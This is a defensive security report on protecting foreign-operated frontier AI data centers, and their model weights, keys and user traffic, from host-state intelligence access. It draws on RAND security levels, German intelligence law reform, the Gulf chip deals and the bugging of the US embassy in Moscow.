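# Protecting a Foreign-Operated AI Data Center from the Intelligence Services of Its Host State

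## What a host state controls by default

A frontier AI data center is a building or campus full of the specialized chips that train the most capable AI models and run them for users. Companies now locate some of these sites abroad. Governments offer them cheap energy, quick permits and subsidies, and a site near its users can respond to them faster, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). In this report, the operator is the foreign company that runs such a site and is responsible for the models in it, and the host state is the country where the site is located.

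The operator owns the servers and perhaps the building, but the host state or companies under its law control the cable that leaves the building, the substation that powers it, the port where the servers arrive and the fire brigade that responds to alarms. The host's intelligence service can pressure the people who run any of these. This is true in friendly countries too. Brookings notes that even close allies have their own legal and intelligence frameworks, which do not always align with U.S. interests. The operator's concern is how much of this access leads to anything valuable and how far locks and cryptography can prevent that.

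### What the building holds

The most valuable thing in the data center is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) concentrated on them because they combine the results of costly computing power, training data and improvements in method. RAND put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. A thief avoids these costs but still needs chips to run the model, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) by RAND's estimate. He also needs the architecture, the layout of the network, which he may be able to infer from the weights. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, added that a thief can strip out the safety training, and that the developer loses control over who uses the model and for what.

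An operator can replace a stolen password in minutes, but it cannot disable a stolen copy of a model's weights, so a thief needs to succeed only once. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

The building may also hold cryptographic keys, training data, research code and user traffic. Keys are short secret numbers that unlock encrypted data, and each is as valuable as the data it unlocks. Training data matters somewhat less, since developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. Research code matters more because it can reveal better algorithms. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that such algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The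 idea behind such a gain may fit in a few lines of code, and people also remember it and discuss it in documents and chats, so it is harder to protect than weights. User traffic is what customers type and what the model answers. Some customers may be journalists, foreign firms or members of the local opposition, and a host's intelligence service could well want their conversations more than it wants the model.

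### Four ways to reach the same server

Home-field advantage is the access a host state has to a site because it controls the surroundings, without first having to break in from abroad. It is distinct from a legal order served on the company, open seizure and hacking, though it is easily confused with them.

A court can order the operator to hand over the data. This requires some paperwork, and the state cannot deny making the demand because a judge has signed the order. Even where the law forbids the company to disclose the order, the company knows about it and can contest it, comply or leave the country. RAND's example of court-authorized access is Carnivore, a tool the FBI used to monitor internet use in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

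The host state can also seize the servers by force. RAND reports that on the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the military sent armed men into data centers nationwide and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. News of a raid gets out within the hour, and whoever holds the encryption keys abroad can still refuse to release them. The state would have the hardware, but it would probably lose the operator and the next few investors.

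Hacking from another country is deniable and, when it works, secret. But it requires skilled people and unpatched flaws in the operator's software, and it must get past the defences on which the operator has spent most of its security budget.

A host state's intelligence service can get into the site through the local utility. If a transformer fails, the operator has to call the utility, and a member of the repair crew may work for the service. The visit costs the state a day's wages and is logged as a repair. If a guard catches that person with an odd device, the government can call them a petty criminal, and the operator will still have to let the utility back in because the site cannot run without it. RAND describes a similar attempt by thieves who posed as night cleaning staff at the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank. They planted keyloggers, devices that record what someone types,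 and hoped to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. A host's intelligence service can recruit the real cleaners instead of impersonating them.

Lawful and covert access can overlap in practice, since an inspector on a lawful fire inspection may leave something behind. The distinction still matters for defence, because the operator can respond to an order or a raid but not to a covert visit it doesn't know about. A government that has paid to attract the site also has good reason to prefer covert access. Brookings treats lawful access, political leverage and physical danger as separate concerns, and raises the last after Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March 2026. Better locks or encryption will not solve these serious problems.

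### The routes in

A route is one way by which the host state could reach data, keys or hardware. Eight of them come with the territory:

| Route | What the host has without effort | What it must still do to reach the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers and cable landings | A copy of whatever crosses the link, with its size, timing and destination; the power to cut the link | Obtain the key to the encrypted traffic, or find a stretch that the operator left unencrypted |
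| Routing and names | Influence over how national carriers direct traffic, and over the registry of the country's domain names | Pose as a machine entitled to receive weights, which takes that machine's secret key or a false certificate (a signed document tying a key to a name) |
| Customs | Hours or weeks alone with servers, disks and spare parts, and a lawful reason to open the crate | Add an implant (hidden hardware or firmware) that survives inspection on arrival and can later send data out |
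| Builders | Floor plans, and hands in the walls and ducts before the first guard starts work | Leave something that the operator's searches miss, close enough to pick up keys or unencrypted data |
| Utilities | The site's power consumption, a reason to visit, and the ability to create that reason with an outage | Get from the plant room to the server hall, or read secrets from electrical signals |
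| Guards | The names, families and licences of the people on the door | Persuade or coerce one of them, and then still deal with a locked machine |
| Emergency and police entry | Entry at short notice, perhaps with the operator's staff outside on the pavement | Do something useful to the hardware in minutes without leaving obvious traces |
| Running hardware | Nothing, until another route brings someone to the rack | Defeat the protections of a chip while it computes on the weights |

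The middle column costs the host state little because the state built most of that infrastructure, including the customs service and the phone company, for other purposes. RAND argues that estimates of an attack's cost tend to mislead for state attackers in general, because a state that already maintains the infrastructure pays only the marginal cost of one more operation.

The host state can also combine these routes. For example, a cable tap that yields only encrypted data becomes far more useful once someone on a repair crew has found the decryption key.

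### Encryption, keys and attestation

Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the right key. Guessing a modern key is infeasible, so an attacker tries to obtain the key or find a place where the data is unencrypted. That place depends on whether the data is being stored, sent or processed.

Encryption protects data at rest on a disk and data in transit over a link. A customs officer who copies an encrypted disk cannot read it, provided the key travelled separately. Someone who taps the cable cannot read the messages either, but can see their size and timing. Encryption does not protect data in use, because an ordinary chip has to decrypt data before computing on it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) accepts that sensitive data must exist unencrypted during computation, which makes the chip's cores attractive targets for physical attack.

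The usual defense is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the rest of the machine. Using one in a data center is called confidential computing. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that it was the strategic next step for protecting model weights, though in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production. It is harder to say how well it protects against someone with physical access to the chip.

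The size of a frontier model's weights gives the operator limited protection. The weights run to terabytes, so the operator can cap the rate at which data leaves the building and make bulk theft impractically slow. But the weights also had to enter the country, over the host's cables or through its customs, and the host's intelligence service can keep a copy of the encrypted version from that point. It then needs only the key, which is commonly 256 bits, or 32 bytes, and too small for a cap on outgoing traffic to stop. A thief can also get the key without logging in. RAND cites an experiment in which researchers extracted decryption keys from outside a room by measuring electrical emanations, with equipment that cost $3,000.

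Much therefore depends on where the keys are kept. The operator can keep the master copies in its home country and release a working key only after attestation, in which a chip provides a signed statement of its identity and the software it is running. The manufacturer builds a private key into the chip for signing these statements, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. When the chip starts up, it takes a fingerprint of the firmware it is loading and signs that fingerprint. A server abroad checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. If both checks pass, the server sends a working key, encrypted so that only this chip can decrypt it. The host cannot forge the signed statement even if it controls the entire network between the chip and the server. However, attestation does not cover the chip's physical surroundings, so a genuine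 chip with approved firmware can pass even if someone has attached a probe to the board next to it.

With these tools in place, each route can be classed as closed, detectable or open. A route is closed if using it yields nothing of value, detectable if using it leaves signs that the operator will probably see in time, and open otherwise. Timing matters most for weights, because a technician who finds a broken seal on Monday is too late if the key was taken on Saturday. The same route can also be classed differently for different assets. A well-encrypted cable is closed for the weights but may be open for anyone who wants to know when a given ministry uses the service and how heavily.

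### The scale, and the attacker it assumes

Most discussions of how much protection is enough use RAND's terms. After interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, RAND listed 38 attack vectors (ways to get at model weights) in nine categories, from software flaws and stolen passwords to wiretaps, break-ins, tampered supplies and bribery. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should withstand. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 most opportunistic professionals, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, and SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable of them.

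In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that a site that only runs finished models can reach it today with proven technology, if the operator accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. The report recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which leaves out most of what a commercial operator would want to do abroad.

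In March 2026, a non-profit task force that works with AI companies and government specialists published a draft SL5 standard (Thiergart et al.). The standard assumes that an attacker at this level can mount an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art and a budget of up to $1 billion. The attacker can also use state infrastructure and access developed over decades.

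Neither RAND's report nor the SL5 draft fully covers attacks by a host state. Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign nation trying to copy the weights secretly. In a single caveat, RAND warns that companies based in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating domestically will have a "significantly harder time" than its discussion implies. The SL5 draft does not discuss the host state. Its closest open questions are how to screen staff in international offices and how to isolate shared power, cooling and fire suppression. Where private vetting falls short, Thiergart and colleagues suggest turning to government. An operator abroad can ask its own government, but the host state holds the local records and police powers that would be needed.

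RAND's scale is also hard to apply to a host state. It combines funding, expertise, manpower, existing access and infrastructure into one ranking, in which each class of attacker can do everything the classes below it can. A host's intelligence service may not fit that order. A middling service that would struggle to hack a well-run company from abroad has, at home, cable access and customs custody that a far stronger foreign service would need years to acquire. It may lack the skill to complete an attack on the chips themselves, though it could perhaps get that skill from a friendly and more capable state. RAND's feasibility scores are also least reliable for the attacks a host is best placed to carry out. Its experts largely agreed about digital attacks but gave widely varying answers on wiretaps, physical access, supply chains and human agents. An operator that bases its security level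 on its host's rank among cyber powers will probably choose one that is too low.

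## Deciding what to run in a given country

An operator can protect some assets completely by keeping them in its home country. Before it signs a lease, it has to decide which workloads, or kinds of computing job, to run in the host country. Brookings asks a similar question for the U.S. government in an August 2026 paper, part of a project supported by Google's philanthropic arm. It asks which assets and workloads can go to which jurisdictions, and under what conditions. Brookings lists what an answer would require but doesn't give one. The work would include separating the types of computing, assessing each host's laws, strategic alignment and security capabilities, establishing who owns and controls the site, and working out which weaknesses technical, contractual or diplomatic measures can fix. Brookings plans to develop this framework over the nine months after the paper, while companies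 are already building.

### What each workload would give away

Training produces a model's weights from data, and inference runs the finished model to answer queries. Developers also use inference internally, to test new models and ideas. A host that got full access to the machines would gain something different from each:

| Workload | What the host would gain | What it would not gain |
|---|---|---|
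| Training a frontier model | Successive copies of the weights, often before release; training code and data; a chance to tamper with the model | Customers' conversations |
| Internal research inference | Unreleased models, and the prompts, code and results in which researchers work out new methods | Customers' conversations |
| Customer inference with the newest model | The finished weights, the software that runs them, and customers' conversations | Training code and most research |
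| Customer inference with an older or open model | Customers' conversations; for an older closed model, weights of declining value | The current frontier model |

Training exposes more than any other workload and has the weakest reason to be abroad. No user is waiting for an answer, so distance hardly matters, and Brookings notes that training runs depend far less on location than inference does. The main reasons to train abroad are cheap power and quick permits. But a training run can last months and save copies of the weights along the way, which gives the host's intelligence service many chances to steal one.

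Research inference is easy to put in the wrong country because it uses the same chips as customer inference and looks much like it from outside. But its prompts and outputs can contain the research itself. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence and other non-cyber ways of obtaining research ideas as highly feasible, even for the weakest class of attacker. The paper's main remedy is compartmentalization, which means dividing the work so that few people and machines hold a complete idea. A national border can serve as one of those divisions if the research stays on one side of it.

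Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company may protect its weights more strongly than its research ideas if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. But stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. At the highest levels of protection, securing ideas may require shielded rooms, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel, all of which are harder to arrange abroad.

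Deciding where to run the newest model for customers is hard because a nearby site gives them faster answers but must hold the full weights. If the operator puts the same weights in six countries, a thief can choose the country where they are easiest to steal. The operator could instead run a smaller model locally and send difficult requests to its home country, which would make those answers somewhat slower.

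Older models are easier to place because their weights lose value. If better algorithms keep halving the computing needed every eight months, a model that took $100 million of computing to train would cost about $12.5 million to match two years later. That estimate assumes that the thief knows the newer methods. It also doesn't account for harm, because a model that could help someone build a weapon can still do so when it's old. Theft isn't a concern for an open model, since anyone can download its weights.

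Customers' conversations are just as private when an older model answers them. Running only open models at a site can therefore protect the operator's intellectual property, but the host state could still use the site to spy on a journalist. Intruders could also reach the company's home network through the site if its administrators use the same accounts and network links as everyone else, so the operator should give those administrators separate ones.

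### Questions about the host

The answers below matter more than a general impression that a country is friendly.

1. **How skilled are its intelligence services, and who might help them?** The operator should count skill borrowed from an ally as the host's own.
2. **Who owns the carriers and utilities?** A state that owns the only phone company can arrange access with one call. Several private carriers make this harder, though licence conditions may still oblige them to cooperate. The operator should also check whether its landlord or business partner belongs to the state.
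3. **What may the services do in secret?** The operator needs to know the rules on interception, hacking and covert entry, who approves each, and whether a company may tell anyone. Silence in the statute book is no comfort, since a service may act without a published rule.
4. **Which other states can reach the host's systems?** They may do so through intelligence sharing, through equipment they supplied, or by breaking in.
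5. **What would discovery cost the host?** Lost investment, chips or military protection may deter it, if it thinks discovery is likely.

The operator must weigh these answers against the workload. A host with weak technical skills but full control of the network may be tolerable for model weights that never leave protected chips, but a poor choice for conversations whose timing alone would identify a source.

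### Whether the host has reason to abstain

A host state that has spent years courting AI companies has good reason not to steal from them, particularly in the Gulf. *If Compute is the New Oil*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a mutual but unequal dependence: the United States relies on Gulf energy and capital to expand AI quickly, and Gulf states need American chips to diversify their economies. A theft that became public could cut off the supply of chips, deter other investors and damage an alliance the host relies on for its defence.

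Whether the risk of exposure deters a host from seeking covert access to the data center depends on how likely discovery is. Let *B* be the value of the access to the host, *L* the loss it would suffer if the access were discovered, and *p* the probability of discovery. A host that weighs only these will go ahead when *B* > *p* × *L*. If the loss would be fifty times the value of the access, the host will still go ahead when the probability of discovery is below 2 percent. Intelligence services choose covert methods to keep that probability low.

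The host may also lose less by spying on the site than it first appears. Once the operator has built the site, it can't easily leave, and Brookings warns that this dependence gives the host leverage. The operator may keep a breach quiet to avoid alarming its customers. Even if the breach becomes public, there may be no proof of who did it. Any loss of investment also usually falls on a different part of the government from the intelligence service that benefits from the spying.

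A host's good incentives are a reason to prefer it over another, but an operator shouldn't remove security measures because of them. The operator can also strengthen those incentives with inspections and alarms. If these raise the chance of detection, *p*, from 1 percent to 20 percent, the host's expected loss from being caught becomes twenty times as large, provided the host believes they work.

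### Access that passes to a third state

Even if a host state honors its commitments, others can exploit the access it has. Many states require phone companies to build interception functions into their networks so that police with a warrant can listen to calls. An intruder who gains control of these functions can listen without a warrant, possibly without the host's knowledge.

*The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) describes how unknown intruders altered the software of telephone exchanges at Vodafone Greece in 2004 and 2005. The manufacturer, Ericsson, had built in a wiretapping function for lawful use, but Vodafone had not bought the management software that would have controlled it and kept records. The intruders switched the function on and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. When they updated their software in January 2005, some text messages stopped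 arriving, and Ericsson found the hidden code while investigating the fault.

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that U.S. officials link to the Chinese state, did something similar on a far larger scale. In November 2024 the FBI and the U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA said that Chinese state hackers had broken into several American carriers, stolen call records and some private communications, and copied information that was subject to court-ordered law-enforcement requests. By August 2025 the FBI said the group had reached 80 countries and at least 200 American companies.

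Because of these cases, an operator should plan against more than the host's own intelligence service. That service may be modest, but whoever has broken into the host's carriers may be much more capable. The host may also pass on data deliberately. The operator should therefore ask how well the host secures its interception systems. A friendly government may be willing to discuss this.

### What the host can fairly want

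The host state has to police the site, put out fires there and, in the Gulf, defend it against missiles. It also has a duty to investigate if someone uses the servers to plan an attack or hack a hospital. If it could never do so, it would have given up authority over part of its territory to a foreign company.

The host may also distrust the company. A foreign AI data center can hold the conversations of the host's ministries, which the operator's home government could seek through its courts or intelligence services. Gulf investors are keeping other options open. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that the Emirati fund MGX has put more money into a data center near Paris anchored by the French company Mistral. A host that asks to examine imported equipment may simply want to know what is in it. The operator can often agree to an inspection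 if its own staff are present and it has not yet loaded any keys.

Some Gulf governments have proposed "digital embassies". CSIS explains that these would let foreign governments and firms keep their data under their own national laws wherever the servers are. Such an agreement could settle which court may order disclosure, but it would not physically stop a technician from tampering with the servers, and an intelligence service acting covertly may ignore it.

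### An allied example: Germany's intelligence reform

Germany shows how much access even a close ally with strong courts may claim. Its intelligence law reform covers the foreign intelligence service, the BND, and the domestic service, the BfV. The cabinet approved the bill on 12 August 2026, according to *Data on demand* (2026) by the law firm Freshfields. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed an amended version on 13 November by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions, according to its own record, *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026).

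As of late November 2026, the reform was not yet law. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, is due to consider it for the last time on 18 December, according to taz's *Reform der Nachrichtendienste*. The chamber had already asked for changes to the original bill (Deutscher Bundestag, *Bundesrat fordert Änderungen am Nachrichtendienst-Gesetz*, 2026). Lawmakers are in a hurry because the Constitutional Court has given them until the end of the year to fix parts of the old rules.

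**Storing traffic.** The BND could keep the content of communications for up to six months and data about them, such as times and internet addresses, for up to twelve. This storage is part of its strategic foreign surveillance, which searches large flows of traffic without starting from a particular suspect. The German Federal Government's *Intelligence services legislation to be reformed* gives these limits for the cabinet bill, and abgeordnetenwatch's *Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026) gives the same limits for the version that passed. Berliner Zeitung's *Geheimdienste dürfen künftig hacken, Daten mit KI auswerten und Wohnungen betreten* gives thirteen months for the data about communications.

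How much the BND could store is less clear. An early draft would have let it keep up to 30 percent of the traffic at the large internet exchange in Frankfurt, according to heise online's *BND should be allowed to hack IT giants and monitor internet nodes*. By July the limit was 15 percent. Schantz's legal opinion for a civil-rights group, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste* (2026), called this limit ineffective because it refers to the networks' capacity, not the traffic they carry. The BND could copy everything on a mostly idle line and still stay under the limit. Schantz also objected that the July draft let the BND pass unfiltered raw data to foreign services, which would be a lawful version of inherited access.

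The German Federal Government says the services could intervene in IT systems where other bodies, such as the police, can't counter a threat equally well. Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the BND, gave the example of shutting down a state hacking group's servers while the group is stealing data from critical companies in Germany. An AI operator might welcome that. According to Schantz, the July draft allowed the BND to direct such active measures only against a foreign power. The BND first had to establish that sustained, planned action by that power was endangering especially weighty interests, and its president had to order the type and scope of the measures.

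beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026) reports that the BfV could redirect or block data during a cyberattack and delete or falsify data stored for a threatening purpose. It could also search computers remotely. Freshfields found that the cabinet bill let the BfV access the IT systems of uninvolved third parties, so an operator could be affected without being a suspect. The early draft that heise online described went further and let the BND secretly enter the systems of uncooperative American technology companies, even inside Germany if necessary to stop a cyberattack. Parliament amended the bill after both accounts were published, so an operator would need its lawyers to check the final wording.

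The Bundesrat approved a separate law on active cyber defence on 20 November. It allows security authorities to redirect harmful traffic and to read, delete and alter data, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Sicherheitsbehörden erhalten mehr Befugnisse bei Cyberabwehr* (2026).

**Entering premises.** The BND could secretly enter homes in Germany to prepare or carry out intelligence measures, and get past locks to do so. According to abgeordnetenwatch, the conditions include a "concretised danger" to an especially important legal interest. In German law, this means that facts already point to a specific threat, even if exactly how it will unfold is still unclear. The BfV could enter to read data from a device or disable a weapon. Berliner Zeitung reports that the power of secret entry extends to business premises, which matters for a data center.

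beck-aktuell says that entry by the BfV always needs prior approval. But Berliner Zeitung also describes a general rule for urgent cases, in which the services can act first and must then seek confirmation at once. An Independent Oversight Council would review the most intrusive measures in advance, though for the BfV some of these checks start only at the end of 2027, according to taz. Leisegang and Biselli (2026), in *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen*, expect the check on BND entry to have little effect. They also report that both services could use other people's video surveillance, including private systems, though the amendments restrict this to particular installations. That could include the cameras with which an operator watches its own doors.

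Supporters see all this as overdue. *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* (Hausding, 2026) reports that Warken said in the first debate that Germany had relied too often on partners for its security. *Unconstitutional?* (DW, 2026) reports that Marc Henrichmann, who chairs the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, says Germany's services are the best regulated in the world. In the same article, the civil-rights group GFF replies that large parts of the bill violate the constitution. A court challenge is likely whatever the Bundesrat does.

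The reform gives no general permission to enter a data center and copy a model for Germany's benefit, and an entry for that purpose would be hard to justify under the danger test. Suspicion of one customer, or an attack launched from rented servers, could meet the test more easily. The July draft also named AI as an example of a disruptive technology of interest to the BND, and required Germany's civilian cybersecurity office to pass unpatched software flaws to the BND, according to Schantz. An operator that reports a flaw to that office should fix its own machines first. On this evidence, running customer inference in Germany is defensible, even with a recent model, if the weights are strongly protected on the chip. The operator should assume that someone is storing its encrypted traffic.

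### The Gulf: large sites and fewer conditions

American companies announced many AI deals with Gulf partners in mid-2025, but the chips arrived slowly because the U.S. Commerce Department had to approve every sale. In November 2025 it approved the sale of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors to G42, the UAE's state-run AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. Just Security estimates that this is enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year.

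The department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to these approvals. An outsider can't tell from that phrase who could enter the buildings or hold the keys. One known purpose of the licences was to limit remote access from China, which mattered because G42 was reported to have ties to the Chinese company Huawei, although CSIS notes that G42 divested from Chinese technology under American pressure.

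On 14 July 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the export category for long-standing U.S. allies. Just Security reports that G42 can now buy advanced chips and host frontier models without the security conditions that applied to earlier shipments. The limits on Chinese remote access ended along with the licences. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become mostly American-owned, but the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments. The rule didn't give Saudi Arabia the same status.

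The change also weakens the incentive argument. When each shipment needed a licence, Washington could respond to a suspicious incident by holding back the next batch. It can still reverse the rule, but that is a much bigger diplomatic step and would probably require better evidence.

War has slowed construction more than regulation has. Just Security found satellite evidence in July that work on Stargate UAE, the country's largest AI campus, was continuing. But Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE had been offline since early March, and Iranian missiles hit its Bahrain sites again that month. If the war delays construction by six months, raises non-IT building costs by 10 percent and adds an annual insurance premium of 0.5 percent of capital spending, the return on a UAE data center probably falls below that of an American one.

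For an operator that still wants to build there, the case for training is weak because the work doesn't need to be near Gulf users and would put the most valuable assets within reach of both the host and Iranian missiles. Customer inference is easier to justify, starting with older or open models. For newer models, the operator now has to negotiate for itself the protections that an export licence might once have required, including rules on who may log in remotely, who may enter the server halls and where the keys are kept.

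## Building the site and connecting power, water and alarms

Local firms will usually construct the operator's building, and their crews may work on the site for a year or more before the first server arrives. During that time, the host's intelligence service can place its own people in the crews or bribe the regular workers. The operator may be tempted to save money on security in this period because it has nothing there to steal yet.

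### What a builder can leave in the walls

The most familiar risk is a hidden microphone, which would be most useful in the offices, where staff talk about shift schedules, faults and each other. In the server halls, a small receiver close to the machines would be more useful than a microphone, because it could pick up the faint electrical and radio signals the machines give off as they run.

A builder can also leave things that collect no information but make later spying easier. A spare conduit (a pipe for cables) might run from a server hall to a manhole outside the fence, so that someone can thread a cable through it years later. A lock might accept a second key, and a door sensor might keep reporting "closed" while the door is open. Builders also see the floor plans, which show where the key servers stand and which cables lead to them. The host state probably has these plans already,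 since the operator will have filed them to get a building permit.

Hidden devices are hard to find once the walls are closed. Reinforced concrete is full of steel, so a metal detector responds everywhere. A radio scanner can't pick up a device that is switched off or that sends its signal along a wire. Inspectors have to open the wall to be sure, and they can open only part of a load-bearing wall.

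### The embassy in Moscow

The United States learned this at its new embassy office building in Moscow. Under a 1972 agreement described in the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*, the Soviet side built the foundation and structure with its own materials. Soviet workers also installed the building's other systems under American supervision. Americans did only the interior finishing of the top four floors entirely themselves.

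Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) describes how little control the Americans had over construction. They accepted precast concrete parts that Soviet workers had made elsewhere with no American present. Their blueprints named the offices, which showed the builders where the sensitive rooms would be. Between 20 and 30 U.S. Navy construction troops watched more than 800 Soviet workers. At the Soviet Union's own new embassy in Washington, about 30 Soviet staff watched about 100 American workers and allowed only concrete poured on site.

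In 1982 a team from the National Security Agency, which handles U.S. signals intelligence, found many weaknesses in the Moscow building. The United States locked the Soviet workers out in August 1985, when the building was about 65 percent complete. Inspectors found reinforcing bars altered to work as transmitters, devices at the welds between steel beams, and a power source inside a wall. The workers had also thrown loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete to confuse scanners.

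Removing the devices was impractical. Hyde (1990), in *Embassy Moscow*, a statement by the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, said that many were embedded in structural parts and that engineers feared further digging would weaken the building. Some types of sensor needed no wire leading out. Hyde also said that an intelligence service might let searchers find a few devices so they would think they had found them all. Old devices could be dangerous too. Microphones that Americans had recently removed from the consulate in Leningrad had apparently been there for decades and still worked.

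Officials then argued for years about what to do. The State Department wanted to demolish everything above the basement and rebuild. GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990) reports the department's estimate for this as $270 million, most of it for security, and puts the alternatives at $222 million to $336 million. The Reagan administration had already rejected tearing down only part of the building as less secure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Decides to Raze Bugged Moscow Offices*.

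In December 1991 the head of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, gave the American ambassador the plans for the bugging system and some of its instruments. The ambassador replied that people would assume Bakatin had held back a quarter. Even the KGB's own plans could not rule out other bugs, because nobody could check that the plans were complete.

Budget pressure eventually led the United States to choose the partial solution. Contractors with top-secret clearance demolished the building down to the sixth-floor slab and built four new floors and a penthouse on top. Armed American guards escorted the materials from Finland. The embassy opened in May 2000 and cost more than $370 million in total. Staff do sensitive work on the new floors and use the old ones for public business.

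An AI operator can copy that division by having its own people build a small clean area and keeping the secrets inside it. This is harder in a data center than in an embassy, where the secrets fit on a few floors, because a site that runs a frontier model may have copies of the weights in every hall.

### The African Union headquarters

The evidence from Addis Ababa is weaker. China paid for and built the African Union's $200 million headquarters there, which opened in 2012. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde, citing anonymous African Union sources, reported that the building's computers had sent data to servers in China every night for five years. The South China Morning Post's *Did China bug the headquarters it built for the African Union?* says Le Monde also reported that a later sweep found microphones in desks and walls.

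China's ambassador to the African Union called the story "preposterous and absurd" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2018). The head of the African Union Commission also rejected it, speaking in Beijing with the Chinese foreign minister beside him (Africanews, *AU has no secret files, nothing for China to spy on*, 2018). Neither the denials nor the anonymous sources settle whether the story is true, and no inspection like those in Moscow has been made public.

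According to Privacy International's *China spies on African Union Addis Ababa headquarter*, the African Union then bought its own servers, declined China's offer to configure them and began encrypting its communications. Encryption would protect data leaving the building, but not conversations near a microphone.

If the report is accurate, the builder's home state was behind the bugging, not the host state. An operator in the Gulf or Southeast Asia that hires a contractor from a third country should ask which government the contractor answers to.

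### The American rules for secure rooms abroad

The U.S. government handles its most sensitive intelligence in rooms called sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs, which are governed by Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705). The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) gives detailed procedures for building them. The specifications address most of the mistakes made in Moscow. For foreign sites outside diplomatic missions, they sort countries and buildings into three categories by technical threat.

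**Workers.** U.S. firms and citizens should do the general construction, although officials can allow foreign workers on military sites. Workers without clearance may install a new building's main utility lines, but someone must watch the points where the lines enter and the trenches as workers fill them in. The rules are strictest for finish work, such as closing walls, sealing wallboard, laying floorboards and painting, which makes sense because the finishing crew is the last to see inside the walls. Only Americans with secret clearance may do this work in countries with a low or medium threat, and elsewhere they need top-secret clearance.

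Construction surveillance technicians watch the workers who lack security clearance. They know the building trades and how devices can be hidden. In higher-threat countries, they start when work begins on the public or administrative areas next to the secure room. Local guards may search people and bags, but only under American supervision.

The rules for materials depend on whether the builders can inspect them adequately. If they can, they can buy the materials from an ordinary American supplier, ship them without an escort and check them on arrival. If they can't, cleared staff can pick the goods at random from local shops, typically choosing among three or more suppliers, without giving notice or saying what the goods are for. Otherwise the goods must come by secure transport, either with a courier who never loses sight of them or in a container that would show any tampering. If the courier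 loses sight of the goods, the builders may not use them in the room.

Everything "from bags of screws to entire air handlers" then goes into guarded storage until it is needed (Society of American Military Engineers, *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*). In the highest threat category, specialists must also sweep a new room for devices.

The specifications call for as few holes in the perimeter as possible. Electrical lines should enter at a single point, and so should communications cables where possible. Staff must label every cable with its exact use. They must also remove unused metal wires or else strip, bundle and ground them. Builders may leave a spare conduit for future expansion if they fill and cap it. The same rule would close off the hidden pipe to the manhole, but only if someone knows the pipe is there.

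### What works on a gigawatt campus

Constant surveillance of workers is hard to maintain on a large site. If a campus had 5,000 construction workers and the operator matched the Soviet ratio in Washington of three watchers for every ten workers, it would need 1,500 watchers. Few companies could find that many people with the right training, and the host state would have to give them visas.

Random buying also works less well at this size. Suppose an intelligence service has altered 1 percent of the wall panels on sale locally. An operator that picks 20 panels has an 18 percent chance of getting at least one altered panel. With 300 panels, the chance is 95 percent. Most altered panels on a large campus would end up where the service can't use them, so random buying still protects any one small room, but it can't keep altered panels out of the whole campus. Courier custody has a similar limit,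 since nobody will escort every load of concrete for a gigawatt site.

The operator also lacks a government's standing. The Department of Defense's *UFC 4-010-05* (2023) notes that agreements with the host nation also govern U.S. military construction abroad. A company has only its contracts, its investment agreement and the local building code, and it can't issue security clearances. Where the American rules allow foreign workers, they call for checks of several sets of records, including the host country's files, but those files won't help the operator identify people working for the host's intelligence services.

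Other parts of the procedure scale well. Blueprints can identify rooms by number on a campus of any size. Watching the places where pipes and cables enter a building is manageable because there are far fewer of them than square meters of wall. The operator can also photograph every wall and duct before workers close it and compare the pictures with the plans. The pictures should show an extra conduit, though not a device inside a concrete beam.

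The operator should let local firms build the roads, outer shell, cooling plant and substation, and have its own crew build closed rooms inside the shell. The rooms that hold keys come first, then those where encrypted traffic enters and is decrypted, then the server halls. The operator could have some rooms made in a factory in its home country and shipped as modules. It should still inspect them, since the National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that manufacturers' claims to meet the standard without modification may not be accurate.

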